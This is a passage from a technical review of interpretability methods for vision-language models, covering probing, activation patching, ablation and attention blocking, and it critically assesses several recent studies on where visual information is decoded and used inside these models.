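| Colour of edge AB | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| Whether edge AB exists | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
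| Direction of edge AB | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Whether a path leads from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 |

The number of edges leaving a node is decodable in the vision encoder, but the model answers most questions about it incorrectly. Edge colour becomes decodable late, yet the model answers questions about it well. The first version of the paper reported only 57.3% accuracy on edge colour, which made late decodability seem a better explanation of the model's errors than it does now.

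The model's most informative failure was on edge direction. Probes could decode the direction from the question's words up to the last decoder layer, but the model's answers were barely better than guessing. The other three models in the study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, performed at chance.

Yoshida and colleagues then tuned the language model with LoRA on 4,900 diagrams and left the vision encoder frozen. Accuracy on edge direction rose to 70.8%, while the layer maps hardly changed. The frozen encoder's output must already have contained some information about direction, which the language model learned to use. The researchers add that linear probes might miss the changes that LoRA made. Tuning the encoder as well helped most with paths, where accuracy reached 68.0%, so the encoder may be partly responsible for errors on paths.

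The original model may have failed because training text rarely mentions which way an arrow points. The researchers found such descriptions in only 646 of the 665,298 samples in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. They did not check Qwen3-VL's training data.

### The same properties in flowcharts

A revised version of the diagram study repeats the probing of Qwen3-VL-8B on flowcharts, where edge information does not emerge late. Every property the researchers tested, including edge direction, was decodable above the threshold in the vision encoder. At the question's words, edge direction and edge existence were decodable only in the decoder's intermediate layers, whereas in the synthetic diagrams they remained decodable through the final layer.

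So the same model and the same kind of probe located information in different places when the style of drawing changed. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the text labels, higher image resolution or more varied layouts may explain the difference. The flowchart test was also narrower. For properties of a node or an edge, it used variations of one flowchart and always the same box or pair of boxes, so its results may depend on that chart.

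The position of the information also differs between models. In LLaVA-1.5, unlike in the other three models, blank background patches predicted node properties better than the patches showing the node did. Neo and colleagues had found that, for photographs, LLaVA-1.5 keeps most object information near the object. The two results are compatible if the model stores information in uninformative patches, because a diagram on a white background has many more of them than a photograph.

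### Traffic scenes

The driving study by Theodoridis and colleagues covers smaller models, with fewer than 4 billion parameters each, because the computers in vehicles cannot run larger ones. It tests whether probes can decode the presence, number, spatial relationship and orientation of objects. In all six models, probes consistently decoded presence in layers from the middle of the vision encoder to the last decoder layer. The study found no explicit linear direction for orientation at any layer of any model, although the spatial arrangement of the encoder's patches sometimes preserved orientation at short distances.

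Both this study and the one on synthetic diagrams found that probes decode what is in the image in earlier layers, and more reliably, than which way it points. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different images and different probes.

Theodoridis and colleagues use their probes to sort wrong answers into perceptual failures, where the information needed for the answer is not linearly decodable by the last layer, and cognitive failures, where it is decodable but the model still answers incorrectly. The distinction helps in deciding what to fix, but the diagnosis can depend on which token positions are probed. For edge direction in the synthetic diagrams, a wrong answer would count as a perceptual failure if the probe were applied to the image patches in the last decoder layer, and as a cognitive failure if it were applied to the words of the question.

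### Can the question alone give 99.37%?

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about simple generated scenes and trained linear probes to classify each question into one of seven types, such as counting or spatial relations. The probe at decoder layer 21 reached 99.37%. Zhou takes this layer to be where visual reasoning emerges.

However, a question's type is determined by its text, and each type has its own templates. The following rule, applied from top to bottom, correctly sorts all 16 example questions in the paper's appendix by type without using any images.

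| If the question contains | Type |
|---|---|
| "pattern" | Pattern |
| "objects" | Global |
| "left", "above" or "below" | Spatial |
| "not" or "either" | Attribute logic |
| "how many" or "number of" | Counting |
| "than" or "as many" | Comparison |
| None of these | Existence |

The rule fits these examples because it was based on them, and it would fail on some other templates. But a probe trained on thousands of questions from the same templates should learn word patterns that work much better.

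The probe's input was the average hidden state over the whole sequence, which included the question. The image comes before the question in the prompt, so the visual tokens cannot contain the question's type unless the image itself reveals it. The image does reveal one type, because pattern questions come with a special panel of coloured tiles. A probe that detected the panel and guessed among the other six types would be right 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/6 = 2/7 of the time, or 28.6%. The reported accuracy in layers 0 to 5 is only slightly higher, at about 34%. Almost all of the rise from there to 99.37% must come from the text.

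The early layers do badly even if the words reveal the type, probably because averaging gives a question of ten or fifteen words little weight among all the visual tokens. Later layers may make the type easier to read from the average by spreading it over more text positions or increasing its scale.

Zhou's only control for the probe is to shuffle the labels, which lowers accuracy to chance (14.3%). As with the probes of Sheta and colleagues, we can't tell from this control how much the question's wording helped the probe. Using a blank image, or questions of different types written in nearly the same words, would show that.

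Probe accuracy peaks at layer 21 but falls only slightly afterwards, to 98.8% at layers 22 and 23 and 96.5% from layer 24 to the end. If the probes were tested on all 1,500 questions in the study's test set, layers 21 and 22 differ by about nine questions. The results table omits layers 18 to 20, and its figure of 58.6% for layers 6 to 11 conflicts with the text, which gives less than 40% for all layers up to 11.

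### How far the maps agree

The table below lists these results with two from earlier sections. Relative depth is the share of decoder layers up to and including the named layer, which corrects for some studies numbering layers from 0 and others from 1.

| Study | Model | Property and method | Position | Where | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dog breed under a new answer format, linear probe | Last token | Layers 12–15 | 38–47% |
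| Yu and Lee | Qwen2-VL-7B | Same | Last token | Layers 10–20 | 36–71% |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Node properties in synthetic diagrams, linear probe | Single image patches | Vision encoder | Before the decoder |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Edge properties in synthetic diagrams, linear probe | Words naming the nodes | Decoder | Varies by property |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Six models under 4B | Presence of an object, linear probe | Averaged visual tokens, plus the last token in the decoder | Middle of the vision encoder onwards | All of the decoder |
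| Zhou | Qwen3-VL-8B | Type of question, linear probe | Average over all tokens | Layer 21 | 61% |
| Fuad and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Flood depth, linear probe | Not reported | First decodable between layers 19 and 23 | 50–60% |
| Mann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correct answer, logit-lens margin | Answer token | Best separation at layer 24 | 78% |

Layer numbers are not comparable between models. Yu and Lee find that answer formatting begins at layer 21 in Qwen2-VL-7B, while Zhou locates reasoning at that layer in Qwen3-VL-8B. Converting to relative depth helps only a little. Even with the same method and photographs, the reasoning stage ends at 47% of the depth in LLaVA-1.5 and 71% in Qwen2-VL.

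Where studies find task information depends at least as much on the property they test for as on the model. Across the three rows for Qwen3-VL-8B, the location ranges from the vision encoder to well past the middle of the decoder. A claim such as "Qwen3-VL understands the image at layer 21" therefore has no clear meaning unless the property is specified.

Studies that examine the last token will tend to find the same property in later layers than studies that examine the image patches, because visual information is decodable at image positions first and reaches text positions later, through attention. Theodoridis and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the last token attends mainly to text tokens, so visual information seems to reach it through the words of the question.

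Linear probes usually work at least as well on the decoder's middle layers as on its last layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues found object properties most decodable at an intermediate layer, and in Qwen3-VL-8B the visual tokens lose some information about node colour and shape after the middle layers. The advantage is often small, though, and in the flood model probe accuracy stayed almost flat from layer 23 to layer 38.

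The other recurring pattern is that late layers shift towards producing the output. In LLaVA-1.5, the dog-breed probes and the logit lens both show this shift starting at about the same layer. This is the better supported of the two patterns, partly because the model must produce its next word from the last layer's hidden state, whatever the task.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest in the table has 11 billion parameters, and Yu and Lee say limited computing resources kept them to models of 7 to 8 billion. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and none of these studies maps a general-purpose open-weight model released in 2026. Yu and Lee also did not test early-fusion models, and they warn that their stages may blur or move in those models.

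## Does the model use the information found in a layer?

In the diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues, probes could read the direction of an arrow even though the model's own answers were close to chance. To find out whether an answer depends on a hidden state, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The main methods are activation patching, ablation and attention blocking.

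### Activation patching

Activation patching moves a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Given two photographs of the same street, one with 30 cm of water and one with 10 cm, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the 30 cm photograph and save the hidden state at one layer and position.
2. Run it on the 10 cm photograph with the same question, and record the logits of "30" and "10".
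3. Run the 10 cm photograph again, replace the hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new logits with those from step 2.

Let Δ be the logit of "30" minus the logit of "10". Suppose Δ is 4 for the 30 cm photograph, −3 for the 10 cm photograph and 1.2 after the patch. The patch has raised Δ by 4.2, which is 60% of the difference of 7 between the two photographs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the 4.2 the indirect effect and the 7 the total effect.

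Only the replaced state differs between steps 2 and 3, so it must have caused the change in the answer. This doesn't prove that the change came from information about water depth. If the 30 cm photograph also has more reflections, information about those may have changed the answer instead. The two photographs should therefore differ only in the property under study.

Patching can also go in both directions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses objects in unexpected colours, such as a blue strawberry. It patches states from runs where the model answers from the image into runs where it answers from prior knowledge, and vice versa. A component's score is the share of answers that flip, so a score of 0.33 in the first direction means that patching it changes a third of the answers from the usual colour to the one in the image, such as from "red" to "blue".

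Patching results depend heavily on which token positions the researcher patches. In Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues' *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which covers nine VLMs, patching all token positions at one layer shifted 60 to 84% of outputs, while patching only the text positions shifted 0 to 2%. The high figure does not single out the chosen layer, because later layers in a model like LLaVA compute only from the current hidden states, and replacing all those states should reproduce the other run's answer at any layer. The low figure is also ambiguous, because later layers can still read the original image from the visual tokens.

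A patch at a single position has the same weakness. If a researcher patches the last position at layer 10, attention in later layers keeps bringing in information from the 10 cm photograph, which may overwrite the patch. In Llama 3.2 Vision, a patch at layer 23 comes before three more cross-attention layers that read the original photograph again. A weak effect there would not prove that layer 23 is irrelevant to depth. (Fuad and colleagues report no patching between floods of different depths.)

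Patching also creates unnatural states, because the patched run combines parts of two photographs. Adding noise makes the states even less natural. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. The model was never trained on such inputs, so it may process them differently from real photographs.

### A patching test that could not succeed

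*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) applied the logit lens to wrong answers on POPE's yes/no questions. In 68 to 91% of the errors made by three VLMs, the correct answer ranked first at one or more middle layers. Zhang then patched states from other photographs into the models. This corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B for any one layer and position. The paper concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer but that it does not influence the output.

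The patching results do not support this, because the replacement states always came from photographs with the opposite correct answer. If the model wrongly answers "no" when an object is present, the replacement state comes from a photograph where "no" is correct, so it should not shift the answer to "yes". The test would therefore show almost no corrections even if the middle layers fully controlled the answer.

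The logit lens result is also doubtful. When the model answered wrongly, its middle layers favoured the correct answer in 95 to 100% of cases where that answer was "yes", but in fewer than 5% where it was "no". Middle layers that favour "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern without encoding anything about the image.

### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a model's computation and measures what the model can no longer do. The part can be a layer, an attention head, a few neurons (as in the tests by Mann and colleagues) or a single direction in the hidden state. To remove a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces each hidden state h with

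h − (h·v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

If accuracy falls when a researcher removes something from a layer, the model needed it, at least under those conditions. But almost any large disturbance lowers accuracy, so the experiment needs controls, such as removing random directions of the same size and testing an unrelated task. Setting a whole hidden state to zero is especially unnatural. Replacing it with an average state, as Neo and colleagues did with visual tokens, is usually milder.

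An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret because the model may have redundant pathways. If two heads both copy the height of the waterline to the last position, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both makes the answer wrong.

Later layers may also compensate for a removed layer. Suppose layer 20 normally adds 2 to the margin of "30" over "10", and layer 25 adds whatever is needed to bring the margin to 3, usually 1. If a researcher removes layer 20's contribution, layer 25 adds 3 and the final margin is unchanged. Layer 20 then looks useless, even though it normally supplies two thirds of the margin. If the researcher also holds layer 25's contribution at 1, the margin falls from 3 to 1, which reveals layer 20's effect.

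### Attention blocking

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, cuts the connection between two sets of positions. To test whether the last position reads directly from the image, a researcher would:

1. Choose a range of layers.
2. In those layers, add −∞ to the attention scores from the last position to every visual token. The softmax then gives these tokens a weight of zero.
3. Run the model and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability before blocking.

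Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* to trace how information from the image reaches the answer. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, with about 920 questions per type. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Falls in probability are relative, so a 30% fall takes a probability of 0.90 to 0.63.

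| Blocked connection | Layers where blocking mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question words reading the image | 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Question words reading the image | Around 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| Last position reading the question words | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, depending on question type |
| Last position reading the image | None clearly | Little for most question types |

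As the previous section suggested, image information seems to reach the last position through the question words. It arrives at those words in the lower layers and at the last position in the middle layers. The two falls for question words involve different parts of the image. In the lowest layers, blocking the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the fall, while around layer 10, blocking the objects had a larger effect.

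The logit lens shows similar timing. At the last position, the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model. The answer first appeared in lower case, and later layers replaced this with the capitalised form that the model outputs.

These layer numbers are approximate because each test blocked nine neighbouring layers at once. For example, the result for layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14. The study used only questions that the models answered correctly, so it does not show where the process fails when they make mistakes.

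When attention from the last position to the image is blocked, image information can still reach that position through the question words. The small effect of this block therefore does not show that the answer does not depend on the image. Blocking also changes the remaining attention weights, which must still sum to one. If the blocked tokens include attention sinks, the weight they normally receive moves to other tokens and may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to image content.

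*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking measures the damage from cutting a pathway, but not whether the model uses that pathway in normal operation. The paper therefore also patches in states from a different image, separately for image tokens and text tokens, and measures how far the model's answer moves towards the answer for that image.

### The three-legged ostrich

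Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, combined probes and patching to study why VLMs miscount. They used 197 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary image and an edited version with a different correct count. For example, one pair shows an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with three legs, and the model is asked "How many legs does this animal have?" about each. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

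The researchers trained a nonlinear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, using ordinary counting photographs that the model got right. They then looked at edited images for which the model wrongly gave the familiar count, considering only layers whose probes had over 90% accuracy on held-out photographs. In 49.8% of these errors, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

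So in about half of the errors, the true count seems to have been decodable at the position from which the model answers. The percentages may be somewhat high, because a case counted if a probe succeeded at any one of several layers. The number of cases to expect by chance could be estimated by checking how often the same probes give the edited count a probability above 50% for the ordinary image.

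Next, they tested whether changes in the probe's output go along with changes in the model's. For each pair, let u be the change in the probe's margin between the edited count and the familiar one, and M the same change in the model's output logits. They fitted

M = a + βu,

with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and a separate value of a for each topic, such as animals or chess pieces. The slope β was 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model also showed strong coupling only in later layers.

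Some of this rise is unavoidable. The model computes its output from the last layer's state at this position, so an accurate probe there must largely follow the output. Probe accuracy also rises sharply only after layer 16, and noisy measurements of u push β towards zero in earlier layers.

Patching gives more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on the ordinary image and replaced the last position's state with the state from the edited image's run, one layer at a time. The effect jumped at layer 27 of 36 (counting from 0).

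| State replaced at the last position | Average shift towards the edited count (logits) | Share of the full shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 | 22 |
| After layer 27's attention | 0.227 | 75 |
| After layer 27's feed-forward network | 0.223 | 74 |
| Output of the last layer | 0.301 | 100 |

Patching after the last layer reproduces the edited image's logits exactly, so the 0.301 in the last row is the full average difference that the edit makes to the model's output. This difference is small, as expected from a model that mostly ignores the edit. It raises the odds of the edited count over the familiar one by a factor of about 1.35. More than half of it reaches the last position through attention in layer 27.

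The paper's conclusion that changing the answer requires the late states, not the earlier ones, is true only of the last position. Attention brings in information from other positions, so what arrived at layer 27 must already have been in the visual tokens or the question words. The edit can reach the answer only through the visual tokens, so their earlier states must matter too. The middle-layer states at the last position may also have more influence than the patch shows, because later layers could still attend to the ordinary image and restore the familiar count.

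The causal test was run only on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the other two models, the only evidence is the correlation between probe and output, and it is not known whether they have a similar jump.

### Do unchanged answers show that a model ignores the image?

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much models use visual detail by blurring images in seven steps until outlines were unrecognisable. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, 29 to 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every level of blur. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

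The 93.3% mostly repeats the model's normal accuracy, because an answer that never changes is correct under blur exactly when it was correct on the sharp image. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the sharp image. If a model answers "no" for every blurred image, all its original "no" answers count as unchanged, even if it reached them using details in the sharp images.

### Counting squares

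The ostrich experiment found decodable information with little measured influence, but information that is hard to decode can also influence a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. The model is an image classifier, so unlike a VLM it has no question input or language decoder. Its answer comes from the CLS token, an extra position that collects information from the whole image.

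One experiment compared images of two objects, A and B, with copies with B removed. In the middle layers, replacing A's hidden state in the one-object run with its state from the two-object run changed the model's count from 1 to 2. A was present in both images, so its state in the two-object run must have contained some information about B. Yet linear probes recovered the total count only weakly from object patches at these layers.

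In the final layers, probes on object patches were over 90% accurate, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Both cases where information can be decoded but does not affect the answer have fairly simple explanations. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the object patches cannot affect the answer after the last layer. In the middle layers, the CLS token still has to read from the object patches, so later attention can overwrite a count patched into it.

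The weakly decodable but influential states may hold part of the calculation instead of the total. Tests with more objects support this. In one, the full image had three objects and the reduced image had only a rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's state from the full image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. A probe for the total could fail on such a state even if a later layer uses it to compute the total.

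The evidence comes from only one classifier, very simple images and 20 patched pairs. The probes had just 750 training images and read one token at a time, so they may have missed information spread across several patches. The study shows that the two mismatches are possible, but not how common they are in VLMs.

### Removing one direction from Chameleon

Probes can also give the same score at every layer while an intervention has an effect at only a few. The Chameleon probe mentioned earlier, with 100% accuracy in all 32 layers, comes from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Chameleon-7B is an early-fusion model that represents images and words as tokens from one vocabulary, but the experiment used only text.

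The probe had to distinguish between prompts from two tasks. One gives the model directions for moving around a grid and asks whether they lead back to the start. The other asks it to evaluate logical expressions such as "True and False". The paper acknowledges that the prompts are easy to tell apart at any depth because the two tasks use such different words.

The researchers then removed the direction that separates the average text token from the average image token. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. The navigation loss was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4, and zero at layer 20. None of 101 random directions matched the effect.

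The probe's accuracy stayed at 100% across layers, so it could not have shown any of this. But the probe also only identifies the task, while the ablation tests how well the model performs it.

It is unclear what the model lost. The navigation question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the model started at 42.0% and fell to about 14%. Such low scores suggest that many responses failed in some way other than choosing the wrong answer, perhaps by not giving an answer in the expected form. In a separate run, the same removal at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 13.2 points instead of 27.6. Adding the direction back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of those points, but adding random directions recovered 6.8 on average.

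The mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses was clearer in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the text–image direction at layer 8, the most influential direction, lowered accuracy on text questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. Yet a probe limited to that direction could tell the navigation and logic prompts apart only 54.0% of the time, compared with 82.5% for random directions.

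The paper also suggests that Emu3, another multimodal model, holds redundant copies of spatial information, because removing the direction from either early or late layers damaged the same tasks. But if the copies could replace each other, removing one should have done little harm. The damage from removing the direction in late layers also disappeared when the researchers recalculated the direction from real photographs.

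None of these tasks includes an image, so the results concern how training on images may affect reasoning about text. They do not show which layers use information from a photograph.

### Decodable or not, influential or not

Information can also be both hard to decode and unimportant. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to generate latent tokens before answering. A linear probe on a latent token predicted the answer's letter with 33 to 42% accuracy, while a probe on the state that produces the answer reached 49 to 69%. Replacing the latent tokens with zeros, noise or tokens from another question changed accuracy on V* by about four points at most. Guo and colleagues also found small effects for similar tokens.

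The table places the clearest examples according to both tests.

| | Intervention changes the answer | Intervention has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | Last position in late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B; CLS token in the final layers of the counting transformer | CLS token in the counting transformer's middle layers; object patches in its final layers |
| Probe does poorly | Object patches in the counting transformer's middle layers; text–image direction in Qwen3-VL-8B | Latent tokens in the five models trained for *Cosine Misleads* |

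Suppose a probe can decode water depth from layer 23 of the flood model, and patching in that layer's activations from a photograph of a deeper flood raises the model's estimate. This would be good evidence that the layer helps to produce the answer. If the patch has no effect, the researcher should repeat it at other positions and block later layers' access to the original photograph before concluding that the model does not use the information.

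If patching works but the probe fails, probes for the position of the wheels or the height of the waterline could show whether the layer holds information that later layers use to calculate depth.

Positions within a layer can differ in both decodability and influence, so a single classification does not fit the whole layer. In the counting transformer's middle layers, object patches are influential but weakly decodable, while the CLS token is decodable but has little influence. A researcher who patches the image positions and probes only the last position could mistake a difference between positions for a difference between decodability and use.

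## Can a layer map tell us which layers to train, skip or read from?

Even if patching shows that a model's answer depends on a layer, another layer may be better to train. Researchers use layer maps to decide which layers to train, skip or read features from. For each decision, a map is worth making only if it gives better results than a rule that needs no measurements, such as using the last layers, spacing the choices evenly or choosing at random.

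### A warning from editing facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. Suppose a researcher wants the model to complete "Paris is located in" with a country other than France. The researcher can use causal tracing to look for the layers that store the fact. This kind of activation patching adds noise to the input (here, to "Paris") and then restores the original states at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of "France" recovers, the stronger the tracing effect. An editing method called ROME then changes the weights of one layer's feed-forward network so that the model gives the new answer.

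Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and tried editing each one at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the ROME editing method, edits tended to work slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

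ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer worked. But Hase and colleagues also found almost no correlation between tracing results and the success of other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Tracing helped to predict success in a variant designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the correct answer despite the noise. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

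One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edit at layer 6 can add enough evidence for the new answer to outweigh a fact stored at layer 17. Training a VLM on thousands of images differs from rewriting one fact, so it needs its own test.

### Questions about documents

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, used linear probes to choose which layers of a VLM to fine-tune. They built four sets of yes/no questions about words, document pages, charts and simple shapes. They trained four probes for every decoder layer, one each on the average visual token, the average question token, the average of all tokens, and the last token.

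The last token usually gave the highest accuracy. The table compares its best layer with the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Example | Best probe (%) | Model's answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | Is the background black? | 92.8 | 68.0 | 24.8 |
| Word recognition | Is the text in the image "Spencerlan"? | 79.8 | 54.4 | 25.4 |
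| Page structure | Is the red boxed region a title? | 92.9 | 66.5 | 26.4 |
| Charts | Is Pale Green the minimum? | 70.5 | 63.3 | 7.1 |

For Gemma3-27B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers on every task. Within each model, probe accuracy rose sharply at about the same layers for all four tasks and often peaked before the final layer.

Probes on the visual tokens stayed near 50% in most cases. This is weak evidence about what image content those tokens hold, because they come before the question and cannot depend on it.

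The gap between probe and answer is hard to interpret because the probe trains on about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples of the task, while the model answers without such training. A model that answers "yes" too often would score badly even if its output scores ranked the questions correctly. Fitting a single threshold to the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores would show how much of the gap comes from this bias. Choosing the best of 64 layers also favours the probe, but with more than 6,000 test questions per task, this should add less than 1.5 points to the gap.

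Another concern is that Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got wrong. They did this to make the tasks harder, and it removed 78% of the examples. The 32-billion-parameter model belongs to the same family and may share many of those errors, so the selection probably lowers its answer accuracy more than the probe's.

The selection can also leak the label. If the smaller model answered the same yes/no questions, the correct answer to every remaining question is the opposite of the smaller model's answer. For example, if it always answered "yes" to questions about black backgrounds, every such question left in the data would have the answer "no", and a probe could learn this from the word "black". In the word task, the false examples use the smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", so a probe may do well by detecting that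 "Spencerlan" is not a real word. Retraining the probes with blank images would measure both effects.

### Training the middle layers

Kawasaki and colleagues divided the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B into lower (0–12), middle (13–43) and upper (44–63) groups, according to where probe accuracy rose. They then fine-tuned different groups on each task. They always trained the output matrix too, and kept the vision encoder and connector frozen. Some runs trained the same layers for all ten epochs, while others switched to a different group after five. The table shows the accuracy of the model's answers. "Amount of training" combines the number of trained weights with the number of epochs, scaled so that training every layer for all ten epochs is 100.

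| Layers trained | Amount of training | Visual attributes (%) | Words (%) | Page structure (%) | Charts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.0 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 63.3 |
| All | 100 | 92.3 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 66.5 |
| Lower | 20 | 65.8 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| Middle | 48 | 93.2 | 70.0 | 82.9 | 66.4 |
| Upper | 31 | 68.6 | 54.4 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
| Lower and middle together | 69 | 90.5 | 74.7 | 85.0 | 66.7 |
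| Middle, then lower | 35 | 95.6 | 73.3 | 82.1 | 67.9 |
| Lower, then middle | 35 | 76.6 | 71.0 | 88.3 | 70.3 |

In Kawasaki and colleagues' experiments, tuning the middle group of layers alone outperformed tuning all layers on two of the four tasks and was slightly worse on the other two, although they write that tuning intermediate layers consistently outperforms tuning all layers. Matching full fine-tuning with about half the training is still useful.

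The best configuration differed between tasks. Training the lower layers and then the middle ones gave the best result on page structure and charts, but scored almost 16 points lower on visual attributes than training all layers. A researcher would therefore need validation data as well as the probes' map to choose among the ten configurations.

The strongest evidence for the map is the comparison between training the middle layers and training the upper layers. Training the middle layers added 3 to 25 points, while training the upper layers added at most 1.2 on any task, so the common rule of training only the last layers would have failed here. The middle group is about one and a half times as large, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

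The reason it fails is less clear. Last-token probes were generally more accurate in upper layers than in lower ones, so the upper layers should have had much of the information they needed. The training was also short, with about 490 weight updates on three of the tasks, and used a learning rate of one millionth. The upper layers may have needed more or larger updates.

Fine-tuning also makes it fairer to compare probes with the model's answers, because both have then trained on the task. With all layers fine-tuned, the model's answers scored 0.5 points below the original model's best probe on visual attributes, 11.8 on words, 9.5 on page structure and 3.9 on charts. Lack of task training therefore accounts for a large part of the original gap. Kawasaki and colleagues instead compare the tuned model's answers with new probes on the tuned model, and find larger gaps.

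Training the middle and upper layers together gave the best scores on DocVQA and InfographicVQA, two tests with open-ended answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored slightly higher than training all layers, with 0.9492 against 0.9474 on DocVQA and 0.8393 against 0.8337 on InfographicVQA, and it took about 37% less time. The other nine configurations scored below the untuned model on InfographicVQA.

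Training the middle and upper layers means freezing only the first 13, which a researcher could do without a map. As with the smaller flood-depth models, there is no control that trains the same number of layers chosen at random or evenly spaced.

### When can visual tokens skip layers?

Visual tokens make up most of a VLM's input, so keeping them out of some decoder layers saves a lot of computation. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for doing this safely. Late entry, in which visual tokens bypass the first few layers, requires that those layers barely change the visual tokens and that text positions attend little to them there. Early exit, in which the model drops the visual tokens after a certain layer, requires only that text positions attend little to them from then on, because changes to visual tokens cannot affect the answer if no text position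 attends to them.

To measure change, Hartman and colleagues use the cosine distance between a token's hidden states at neighbouring layers, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. They prove that a small distance limits how much the layers can differ in what they reveal about a target. If d is the average distance, the mean squared difference between the best predictions from the two layers is at most

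4(α² + β²)d.

Here α and β are upper limits on how fast the best prediction from both states together can change as either state changes, with all states scaled to length 1.

The guarantee is only useful if α and β are small, and the experiments do not measure them. Suppose making a shallow flood 30 cm deeper moves each layer's state by only 0.05. Then α + β must be at least 600. With a cosine distance of 0.02, the bound is at least 14,400 cm², which allows the two depth estimates to differ by 120 cm on a typical image. A layer can therefore look redundant by cosine distance and still make an important change to the depth estimate.

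The late-entry experiments contain a similar warning. The table shows results for questions about text and documents when visual tokens skip four layers.

| Model | Cosine distance at layer 4 | Accuracy without skipping (%) | Accuracy after skipping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.020 | 57.9 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.019 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.007 | 70.3 | 54.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT had the smallest distance and lost by far the most accuracy. The same was true on the other three groups of tasks. Perhaps its text positions read the image earlier, which would violate the attention condition. But Hartman and colleagues only compare attention with that in the middle layers and set no threshold, so the condition is hard to apply in advance.

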